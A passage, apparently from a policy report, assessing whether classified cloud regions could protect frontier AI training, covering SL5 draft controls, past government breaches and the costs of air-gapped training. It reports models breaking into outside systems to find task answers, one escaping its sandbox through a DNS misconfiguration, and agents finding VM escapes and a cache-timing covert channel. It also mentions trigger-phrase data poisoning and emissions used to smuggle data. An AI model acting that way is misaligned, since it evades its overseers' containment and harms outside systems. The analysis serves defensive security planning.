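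These rules partly make up for weak private vetting, but they would be useful in a classified region too. A clearance reduces the chance that an employee is working for a foreign service, and a two-person rule limits what such an employee could do alone. But the developer needs enough highly vetted staff to cover every shift in pairs.

**Screening of incoming data.** Guards at a classified region's transfer points already inspect files, mainly for harmful code. Training data can be dangerous even if it contains no harmful code. For example, an attacker might plant documents that teach a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require developers to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated detectors have screened it. Human reviewers look at what the detectors flag, or at a sample of it if there is too much.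 The developer also records which version of the detector checked each file, so it can recheck files when detectors improve.

Screening training data for tampering is the weakest of the additions. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that only a research breakthrough would fully solve the problem. Staging still lets the developer stop bad data it recognises, but no site can currently guarantee that a state won't tamper with a model through its training data.

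Traffic between buildings has to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer. If a spy agency knows of a flaw in one, the other still keeps the traffic unreadable. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". Each device needs validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the government's standard for encryption modules.

Classified users have an advantage in encryption because government agencies and their contractors can get Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies to a higher standard. The draft is stricter about cables, requiring protected conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, whereas SCIF rules require them only for unencrypted traffic. Even with all these measures, Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

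ICD 705 already covers the faint signals that equipment gives off, but the draft adds shielded enclosures for the racks that process protected models. The enclosures must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power, across a wide range of frequencies. One reason is that a model trying to smuggle information out might deliberately vary the chips' emissions. The draft leaves open whether every rack needs the full specification, which would make a large difference to the cost of a big cluster.

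### Gaps inside the cluster

The July 2025 AI Action Plan asked for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson) is a response to that request, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). In February 2026, five months before the draft, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis of widely used standards such as ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53. Because IL6 is based on SP 800-53, most of the gaps probably carry over to classified regions.

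One gap is monitoring the traffic between a cluster's own machines, which moves very fast and in sudden bursts. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that accelerator networks have nowhere for security teams to inspect this traffic, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with it. An air gap doesn't help against an intruder who is already on that network. Encrypting the links would stop the intruder from reading the traffic but would not reveal the intrusion.

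Management controllers are a less familiar weakness. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, update its firmware and change how it boots. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software running on that system may not detect an attack on the controller. Guo and Tomlinson describe known flaws that leaked passwords, gave outsiders full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller into the server. These controllers share a management network, so one break-in could spread across the cluster.

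The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as among the most sensitive in the building, with isolation, restricted access and vetted firmware suppliers. A classified region already does part of this, since DISA requires dedicated management systems and cleared administrators at IL6. These requirements reduce the number of people who can reach a management controller, but its firmware may have the same flaws as in a public data centre.

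Checkpoints are the third gap. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which engineers can resume after a failure. They need many of them because hardware in these data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. NIST's draft treats checkpoints mostly as a means of recovery. The Foundation for American Innovation also treats them as portable copies of the model, which a thief could take or a saboteur could alter before training resumed. A developer worried about theft would do better to follow the Foundation's advice and guard checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

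Existing IL6 regions leave the encryption of checkpoints to the customer. A developer could fix most of this problem by storing checkpoints inside the weight enclave, encrypting them, and checking that they haven't been changed before each restart. It could also save fewer checkpoints by using dynamic replay, which Guo and Tomlinson describe. After a failure, the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of the training step, so engineers don't have to restart from a checkpoint.

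Detecting a break-in might also lead to an expensive decision, because stopping a run to investigate leaves the whole cluster idle. Managers therefore have a reason to wait for stronger evidence while the theft continues. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to agree on definitions and response plans for weight theft, poisoned checkpoints and sabotage, which any developer could do now without new technology.

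Neither document is a finished standard. The Foundation for American Innovation considered data centres with one owner and one tenant, so its analysis would need extending for a shared site. Guo and Tomlinson left out the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff, which a separate initiative will cover. They say no established standards exist yet for AI data centre security. NIST took comments on their draft until 25 September 2026.

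Wiley Rein expects the final version to be included in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. It may be slower to reach classified regions, because NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve them. DISA or the Committee on National Security Systems would probably have to adopt it. Other groups are also writing standards, so a developer may soon have several overlapping drafts to choose from. The NIST workshop also included talks on RAND's SL3 standard and on a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

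### What classified regions already have

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that private laboratories would find some of the regions' protections very hard to copy. Their private vetting scheme has five levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and people at the top two levels also have interviews. The company screens staff again every 13 to 18 months. But it can use only sources lawfully open to private firms, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help to meet the draft's standard.

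Accreditation has a similar problem, because the security chief or site manager who would certify the building under the draft works for a company with a launch date to meet. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Government inspectors have no stake in a particular developer's schedule.

The buildings are also an advantage, since shielding is easiest to install during construction. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the government on AI security, told TIME's *Exclusive Report* in 2025 that dozens of commercial sites might end up as "stranded assets" that nobody could upgrade far enough. The number is hard to check because the public version of the firm's report had redactions, and the firm sells advice on this subject. It is reasonable to expect that some existing buildings will be hard to upgrade, but that also applies to classified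 regions, whose rooms may have the right walls and alarms but lack the power and cooling for dense racks of accelerators.

Intelligence support is probably the hardest to replace. The NSA knows about attack methods that no company has seen. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers couldn't reproduce these exercises. Nevo also proposes that the intelligence agencies collect and share information about threats to AI companies, and give key employees the security clearances to receive it.

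Recent reports suggest how much the laboratories need this help. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a December 2026 Financial Times story that cited two people familiar with the matter and put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against advanced state hackers and sophisticated insiders. That admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

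Most of what classified regions lack is technology that a host could buy or build once it exists. Laboratories would need the same chips, limiters and detectors in their own buildings, and would also have to replace the clearances, inspectors and threat information that classified regions already have. On security alone, adding the SL5 measures to a classified region looks better than building everything privately.

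### How far the design supports premise 1

How soon a region could adopt the additions depends on who must do the work. The timings below are rough judgements based on the draft's requirements.

| Addition | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rules | Developer and host | Within months |
| Outgoing cap and double encryptors | Host, with the developer choosing the rate | Before the weights arrive |
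| Weight enclave | Host and developer | When the host installs the cluster |
| Signed code only | Developer, with support from chip makers | Partly now; fully once the chips allow it |
| Shielded racks | Host and equipment makers | During construction |
| Link encryption and protection from the host | Chip makers | Years ahead, before they finalise a design |
| Reliable data screening | Researchers | Unknown |

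Existing classified regions were not designed for SL5 and, on paper, do not meet it. They could still be a large improvement. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND expects organisations to implement in six to twelve months. RAND adapted these controls from SP 800-53, so an IL6 region should already have many of them, along with stricter rules for staff and buildings than most companies have. A carefully configured tenant can therefore probably meet SL3, and SL4 is plausible.

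SL5 is much closer to achievable for running a finished model than for training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers could build SL5 inference sites today with proven technology, including strict internal partitions and devices that pass data in only one direction. These sites would need fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. A government agency that wants a stable model could accept those limits, but they would be hard for a training team, which changes its software constantly.

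Premise 1 is therefore false, by design, for training in today's regions against the strongest attackers. A new region could come much closer to satisfying it if its builders included the enclave, the cap and the shielding from the start and chip makers delivered the missing features. The Task Force hopes that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Those prototypes should show whether the cap and signed-code rules are workable in real training. Until then, the case for SL5 training rests on a first draft that leaves important questions open.

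## How accredited government systems have been breached

The SL5 draft shows what a classified region lacks on paper. Premise 1, that such a region would resist the attackers frontier developers face, also needs checking against actual failures. No public report describes a foreign break-in at a commercial classified region, so the evidence comes from similar systems, namely unclassified government clouds that the same companies run and classified networks that the government runs.

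### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals on Exchange Online, Microsoft's internet-facing email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to ProPublica, the officials' accounts were in GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. FedRAMP had authorized GCC for unclassified government work.

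When a user signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The mail servers trust any token with a valid signature. The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so they could forge tokens. A flaw in the software that checked tokens let the consumer key work for government mailboxes too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

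The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of federal officials and industry experts, concluded that the theft was preventable. Microsoft changed its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped changing them because the process had caused an outage. A key due for retirement that year therefore still worked in 2023, and no alarm warned anyone of its age. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using detailed logs for which it had paid extra.

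The Board found that other large cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or exposed the forgery. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise one it never issued. Customers could therefore learn little from FedRAMP approval about how well a company protected its signing keys. The Board found that federal rules did not consistently require sound practice in this area. It asked for changes to FedRAMP and SP 800-53, both of which IL6 builds on.

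A classified region would have stopped this theft, because hackers on the internet could not have presented a forged token to it. The flaw could still have existed there, since classified regions run much of the same software as public ones, and someone already on a connected classified network might have exploited it. In a region shared by several AI developers, a similar flaw could give one developer access to another's storage.

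Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how the key got out when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 it had announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when it crashes. On this account, staff moved the dump from an isolated network to an internet-connected one for debugging, and the hackers later took over an engineer's account that had access to it. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

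The crash dump theory is unproven, but it is relevant to AI training because Microsoft confirmed that its procedures had once allowed such files to leave the isolated network. Engineers who maintain a classified region also need diagnostic files, and some of the people best able to read them work outside it. A memory dump from a training cluster could contain part of the model, so the host would have to guard dumps as strictly as the weights. The six-month delay is also a warning to tenants, who would depend on their host for an honest and prompt account of any break-in, so a developer would want its own copy of the logs.

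### Digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department restricts access to its sensitive data by citizenship, so Microsoft had "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances, apply the engineers' fixes. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were asking them to do.

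Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China. Pentagon officials under three administrations did not notice the practice, which Microsoft called "tightly monitored". According to the reporting, the practice created an opportunity for espionage, but nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used it.

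Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work within days, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an investigation and said that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain the department's systems. The new rules are narrower. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reported in September that they ban staff based in China but require vendors to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. This implies that some such work may continue.

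Nobody has reported escorts passing on foreign engineers' fixes in an air-gapped region. IL6 requires the cloud company's staff to be US citizens and its management systems to be closed, so a region that followed the rules would not have the same weakness, but it could have a milder one. Uncleared engineers write much of the software that cleared staff install there, and how secure that step is depends on whether the cleared person understands the code. An AI developer that kept its foreign researchers outside and had cleared colleagues run their code would have the same problem. Those colleagues would need to be able to spot a harmful change, and people with that skill are scarce and expensive.

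### How FedRAMP approved GCC High

GCC High is Microsoft's more secure government version of Office, for sensitive but unclassified information. In a March 2026 investigation, ProPublica used internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to describe how GCC High won FedRAMP authorization.

The Justice Department adopted Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 after its own review, and the package then went to FedRAMP. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They started with email as a test case and never got past it. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024, and his team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC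 High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. By then several agencies relied on it, and the reviewers wrote that refusing authorization would disrupt those agencies.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it requested. This criticism has some merit, since the FedRAMP team asked for the same diagrams for three years and probably did not explain well what it needed. But members of the team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail.

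Outside assessors did not make up for the gap. The cloud company chooses and pays them. A former reviewer said two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. IL6 relies on the same kind of assessor, although DISA reads the report and makes its own decision. FedRAMP now has about two dozen staff and a $10 million budget. Its parent agency says FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

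It is unclear whether DISA's reviews of classified regions are more thorough, because the files are not public. The pressure that decided the GCC High case could also arise at a shared AI site. Once several developers had expensive training runs under way, an official who found a serious fault would have to choose between accepting it and stopping all of the runs. It would be much easier to refuse accreditation before the first developer moved in.

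### How much the unclassified cases prove

The email theft, the escorts and GCC High all involved systems that are easier to reach than a classified region, because they are connected to the internet and have looser staffing rules. An older case suggests that this difference matters. *U.S. Government Computers Attacked from China*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a Washington Post report on intrusions that American investigators code-named Titan Rain. Officials said the attackers had got into hundreds of unclassified government networks but no classified ones. Officials might have said this even if it were false, but it is consistent with isolation working.

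These cases are better evidence about the companies. Microsoft's security culture, which the Board called inadequate, would affect any region it ran. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another break-in, which the Board attributed to a different state's hackers, who reached executives' email, source code and internal systems on the company's own network. Source code for a public cloud could help an attacker find flaws in a classified one, so the air gap does not fully isolate a region from security failures elsewhere at its provider.

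### Malware on the Secret and Top Secret networks

The best-documented failure of an air gap happened in 2008, on networks that the military ran itself. That October, NSA staff noticed a signal from a program inside a classified network that was trying to contact its maker. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reported that the program had arrived on a thumb drive and was copying itself onto others. Lawfare noted that it was on both SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, and JWICS, the Top Secret network. According to CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, the infection began when someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

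The malware was not sophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of a worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the officers who cleaned up the infection doubted this. The clean-up took nearly 14 months. After more than a month of trying, the general responsible for defending the networks still could not find out how many computers were on them.

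A classified region should handle such an infection better because one company runs all the machines and keeps an inventory, and incoming files are inspected. But staff still carry data in, and a training team would need far more data than an office of analysts.

It is unclear whether the worm sent anything out. The classified networks had only very limited links to the internet, so its maker may never have received its signal. An air gap that lets malware in can therefore still protect model weights, because a thief also has to get several terabytes out. It is much less useful against sabotage, because malicious code can corrupt a training run or plant a hidden flaw in the model without contacting anyone.

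### Cleared people on isolated networks

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took an estimated 1.5 million classified documents in 2013, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). Snowden and his supporters dispute much of the committee's report, especially on his motives, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) recounts. Nobody disputes that he had permission to be on the network. The NSA's systems were accredited and Snowden had a clearance, but neither safeguard stopped him from taking the files.

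Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets on the chat service Discord, is a closer parallel to the staff of a cloud region. He maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence wing and had access to JWICS. Defense One (2023) quoted the Air Force inspector general's finding that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but "do not require access to intelligence content". The wing had treated a clearance as if it were a need to know. A host's administrators also need access to the systems but not to the model weights stored on them, so a developer would want to encrypt its weights and keep the keys.

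Colleagues saw warning signs well before the leak became public. Someone caught Teixeira reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and told his supervisor, who made no written record. ABC News (2023) reported that a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note in September. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked that he had. According to CBS News, others in the unit knew more but kept quiet because they feared security officials would "overreact". The inspector general thought a single report could have ended the leak months earlier. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

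A classified region would share this weakness, because it depends on the same clearances and on colleagues willing to report each other. Clearance probably keeps out many people who would leak or spy. But it cannot guarantee how someone will behave years later, so the SL5 draft adds two-person rules for anyone who handles weights.

### What the silence about classified regions shows

Amazon's first classified region has operated since 2014 with no reported breach. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. If p is the prior probability that a foreign service has broken in, and q is the probability that the public would know by now if it had, then the probability of a break-in given no reported breach is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

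Suppose the probability of a break-in is 20 percent before considering the lack of public reports. If a break-in would have had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports lowers that probability to about 2 percent. If the chance was 50 percent, the probability falls to 11 percent, and if it was 10 percent, to 18 percent. These figures are illustrations, since nobody outside government can estimate the initial probability with any confidence. But a quiet theft would likely have a low chance of becoming public, because the defenders would have to notice it and someone would then have to reveal it.

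Microsoft announced the Exchange Online theft within a month of its discovery because it had private customers around the world to warn. Breaches involving secret material have taken longer to become public. Russian hackers took NSA files from an employee's home computer in 2015, but the story came out only in October 2017, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Targeted NSA Employee's Home Computer* (2017). The NSA found Chinese hackers deep inside Japan's military networks in 2020, and the public learned of it years later from The Washington Post, as Schneier noted in *China Hacked Japan's Military Networks*.

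The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported the 2008 worm within weeks, after a sudden ban on thumb drives revealed it, though officials did not describe the breach publicly until 2010. A disruptive infection on thousands of machines is hard to hide, so the lack of similar reports about classified regions is moderately good evidence that none has happened there, but poor evidence that nobody has copied a few files. The known insider cases are also biased toward visible breaches, because Snowden and Teixeira both put their material where the public would see it, while a spy who stole weights for a government would keep them private.

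### Weights compared with documents

A bandwidth cap on the outgoing connection protects model weights better than documents, because a thief with half of a model's weights has very little, while each stolen document is useful by itself.

Size is less of an obstacle to someone who can copy files onto a portable drive. If Snowden's 1.5 million documents averaged one megabyte each, which is only a guess, they came to 1.5 terabytes, more than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. The Pentagon banned thumb drives because of the 2008 infection, but an Army analyst, Chelsea Manning, still copied whole databases onto removable media for WikiLeaks, as emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* pointed out. Model weights are hard to carry out only if the host disables the ports, encrypts the storage and searches people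 at the door.

None of this protects training methods, which a researcher could write down or paraphrase. What Teixeira wrote on a sticky note was enough to worry his colleagues, and prosecutors alleged that he shared rewritten versions of what he had read. The usual remedy is to give each person only the information they need, but Teixeira's wing failed to enforce that rule. It would be harder to enforce in a laboratory, where researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's results.

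## Whether frontier training can be done behind an air gap

A developer in a classified region would have to train its models under door searches, disabled ports and need-to-know rules, all of which slow people down. Premise 3 is that the developer could do this. Some stages of training suit an isolated site, and others need new tools. The research that goes on around a training run is the hardest part to move inside.

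### Data, code and small experiments

Training data only has to travel inward, which suits an air gap. A text dataset of 25 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, would take up about 100 terabytes. That would fit on a few large drives or pass through a one-way link of 10 Gbit/s in about 22 hours. Video takes far more space, but a developer could load it over several weeks before the run.

Screening the data takes much longer than copying it. The detectors that Thiergart and colleagues require would also have to check prompts, code and configuration files. If they flagged one in a thousand of 10 billion documents, reviewing the 10 million flagged documents at a minute each would take about 80 person-years, so in practice reviewers could read only a sample. Setting the detectors to flag fewer documents would reduce the work but let more poisoned documents through.

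Some data also arrives late in training. Developers pay outside experts to write and grade examples, and graders need to see the current model's answers. Behind an air gap, graders would have to work in accredited rooms or wait for staff to export those answers.

Engineers normally download a new version of an open-source package whenever they need one. Behind an air gap they would use an internal copy of the package library, which the host would check and refresh on a schedule. That is good enough for routine work, but it would be inconvenient when a run hits a bug whose fix has not yet reached the internal copy.

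Before a large training run, researchers try ideas on small models, and most of the ideas fail. The SL5 draft allows these experiments outside the weight enclave, but researchers would still have to work in rooms built to SCIF standards, generally without windows and with no wireless devices.

### The main run and its repairs

Pretraining, the main and longest stage of training, is probably the easiest to isolate. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The developer has mostly settled the code and data by then, and few people need to touch the machines.

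Scientific supercomputers are the nearest precedent. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have run simulations on isolated machines for decades, with thousands of processors working on one job. NIST's July 2026 workshop included a talk on this comparison by Lowell Wofford of AWS, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", though the published programme gives only the title. The hardware is similar enough to be encouraging. But a weapons simulation changes slowly, needs little outside data and serves a small group of cleared scientists, while an AI developer keeps changing its code, wants fresh data and intends to sell the result.

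An air gap also slows urgent fixes during a training run. If the model's errors suddenly grow, an engineer has to change the code quickly. The on-call engineer at an ordinary company logs in from home, but at an isolated site the engineer has to travel to an accredited room. In a weight enclave, colleagues must also test and sign the fix before it runs. If a 90-day run needs 15 urgent changes and the cluster sits idle for eight hours each time, the run takes five days longer. If each change takes a full day, it takes 15 days longer. The developer could reduce the delay by keeping reviewers on every shift.

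Hardware repairs are a steady burden. If 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. Each technician would need a clearance or an escort, the site would have to stock spare parts, and the manufacturer could not diagnose faults remotely. The host would probably have to destroy failed drives that had held checkpoints, since returning them for repair could expose the model.

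### Reinforcement learning with a stored copy of the web

After pretraining, developers improve the model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks now involve running code, browsing websites or using applications. An air gap would cut the model off from live websites.

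OpenAI says that neither training nor most evaluation of its frontier models needs the live internet. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the company's announcement on 23 October. The models still use browsers and coding tools, but they reach what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an article in Greek.

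OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, so isolation gained a second purpose in 2026 besides keeping spies out. In July, OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The press also reported months of incidents in which models broke into outside systems to find answers to their training tasks.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that on 20 September a model got out of its offline environment through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book. OpenAI paused frontier training and had teams of agents look for other weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without OpenAI's monitors noticing, but they did find unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to signal to each other by altering data in a processor's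 cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI resumed frontier RL on 1 October.

With a complete air gap, the DNS mistake would not have let agents reach an outside network, because none would have been connected. The other weaknesses would have remained, since they let agents move or communicate between machines inside the site.

OpenAI's change is the best evidence so far for premise 3, but it supports only part of that premise. The company cut off its models, but its statement does not describe moving researchers into sealed rooms or disconnecting its offices from the clusters. The statement also includes no figures on whether models trained this way perform worse.

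OpenAI wrote that tighter research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in RL on models intended for release and said the largest planned RL run was on hold. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads individually.

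Some of the engineering work needed to train without live internet access will recur, because thousands of researchers build and modify the environments in which models train. An OpenAI security engineer made this point in September, according to InfoCom, in reply to people who kept telling the company to unplug its models. A month later OpenAI announced that it had removed live access, so the obstacle was evidently the engineering work. A stored copy of the web and the tools around it would also be useful at an air-gapped site, so a developer that already has them would have less left to build.

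The SL5 draft also makes RL harder. Code that a model writes is unsigned, so it cannot run in the weight enclave, and each command the model sends to its tools has to cross the capped outgoing connection. If 50,000 copies of a model work at once and each sends out a kilobyte every ten seconds, they need 40 Mbit/s in total. A thief with that bandwidth could remove a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. Tasks that a fixed, signed program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers, could stay inside the enclave.

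### Evaluation and release

Most tests of a finished model would work behind an air gap. Exceptions include tests of how an agent handles live websites, which the developer could run later on a copy of the model outside. Independent testers, who usually reach a model over the internet, would have to travel to the site or rely on the developer's staff to run their tests.

Moving the finished model out is physically simple, since the weights fit on one encrypted drive, but the exported copy is only as safe as the system that receives it. If a developer put its best model on internet-connected machines a month after training ended, the air gap would have protected that model only during training and the month after it. The developer could instead sell a smaller model trained to imitate the large one and keep the large one inside for its own research. That would protect the best weights for longer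 but give up whatever customers would have paid for the better model.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Defense Department was discussing letting AI companies train models on classified data (summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). Companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. Language models already on classified networks could process secret files but had not been trained on them. The department would own the data, and the first trials would use unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

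Further training of a finished model is a much smaller job than training a frontier model from scratch. The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so for the same model it depends on the number of tokens. If the original model had trained on 25 trillion tokens and the department added 10 billion, the extra training would need about 1/2,500 of the computing. If the original training had kept 100,000 chips busy for 90 days, 1,000 chips could finish the extra training in under four days. Repeated passes over the data or a round of RL would add to that, but the job would still be far from frontier scale.

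The staffing is different too. Company employees would rarely see the classified data, and only with a clearance, whereas a developer training its own frontier model would need its engineers working on the system every day.

The Defense Department's main worry about training models on classified data is that secrets will leak through the models' answers. In Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that if the whole department shared one model, people could learn things from it that they had no clearance to know. A developer training on public text would not have this problem, but it would need to keep the model's weights secret.

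The public steps since March, including the May agreements, have mostly concerned finished models. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carried a Reuters report, said that newer AI suppliers could now get onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. This suggests that officials can speed up the paperwork when they want a product, but approving a finished model is simpler than approving a training operation whose software changes constantly.

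Vendors now sell tools for training specialised models, a smaller job than frontier training. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product launched in June that lets agencies train Nvidia's open models on their own data in isolated systems and keep the resulting weights. Salesforce launched a similar platform in December (Help Net Security, *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries*, 2026).

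On 27 October Emil Michael, the department's research chief, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the study will cover the buildings, computing and network equipment that suppliers need, how they could access customers' data, and whether one security authorization could serve several parts of the department. Seven months after the training plan became public, the department was still studying basic requirements, so frontier training on its networks probably won't happen soon.

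### One run across several buildings

Developers have reason to spread a training run over several sites, because a single site may not have enough power. The SL5 draft makes this very difficult because it limits each weight enclave to one building and requires drives for large transfers.

In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the model, called gradients, at every step. If a model with a trillion parameters were trained across several sites, each site would have to send about a terabyte per step, at one byte per gradient. With 30-second steps, the link between sites would have to carry about 267 Gbit/s, more than 26,000 times a cap of 10 Mbit/s. Even one exchange a day would need 93 Mbit/s.

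Compressing the gradients would reduce the data that sites must exchange, and some methods let sites train separately for a while before merging their results. But the longer the sites work apart, the more their copies of the model diverge. At 30 seconds a step, a daily exchange would leave 2,880 steps between merges. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example in which several sites do RL and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. RL suits this arrangement because much of the work is attempting tasks, which each site can do alone. They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules.

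Encrypting the link between sites would help against someone tapping the cable, but not against an intruder already inside the enclave, so the cap would still be needed. Uncompressed gradients take up about as much space as the weights, so an intruder could use a link fast enough to exchange them every 30 seconds to copy out the whole model in 30 seconds. Until somebody finds a way to train with much less communication, a developer following the draft would have to fit the main run into one building.

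### The cost to researchers

People who know the laboratories expect isolation to hurt staffing and productivity. Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that few frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also thought that the strict compartments typical of government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Her view carries some weight because she wants the laboratories to reach SL5 and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

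Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly told Fortune, in remarks relayed by InfoCom, that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever they were. He doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. If all the leading developers accepted the same burden, the competitive disadvantage would be smaller, though each would still lose time.

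The SL5 draft avoids the move to Iowa by letting one air-gapped network include distant offices, such as one in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Researchers could then commute to a sealed floor in a city. An attacker who broke the encryption might see research code and model outputs, but the weights would stay in the enclave behind the cap.

City offices would still be awkward places to work. The draft's escort rule applies to every room with network access, so, read literally, it would require most researchers to have an escort at their own desks. With ten researchers to a room, a team of 500 would need at least 50 of the most trusted staff as escorts. A later version will probably have to relax the rule for rooms with no direct access to weights.

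Few measurements of the slowdown exist. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, and blamed missing tools such as AI agents and access to email. A developer behind an air gap might avoid this problem by installing its own models inside as coding assistants.

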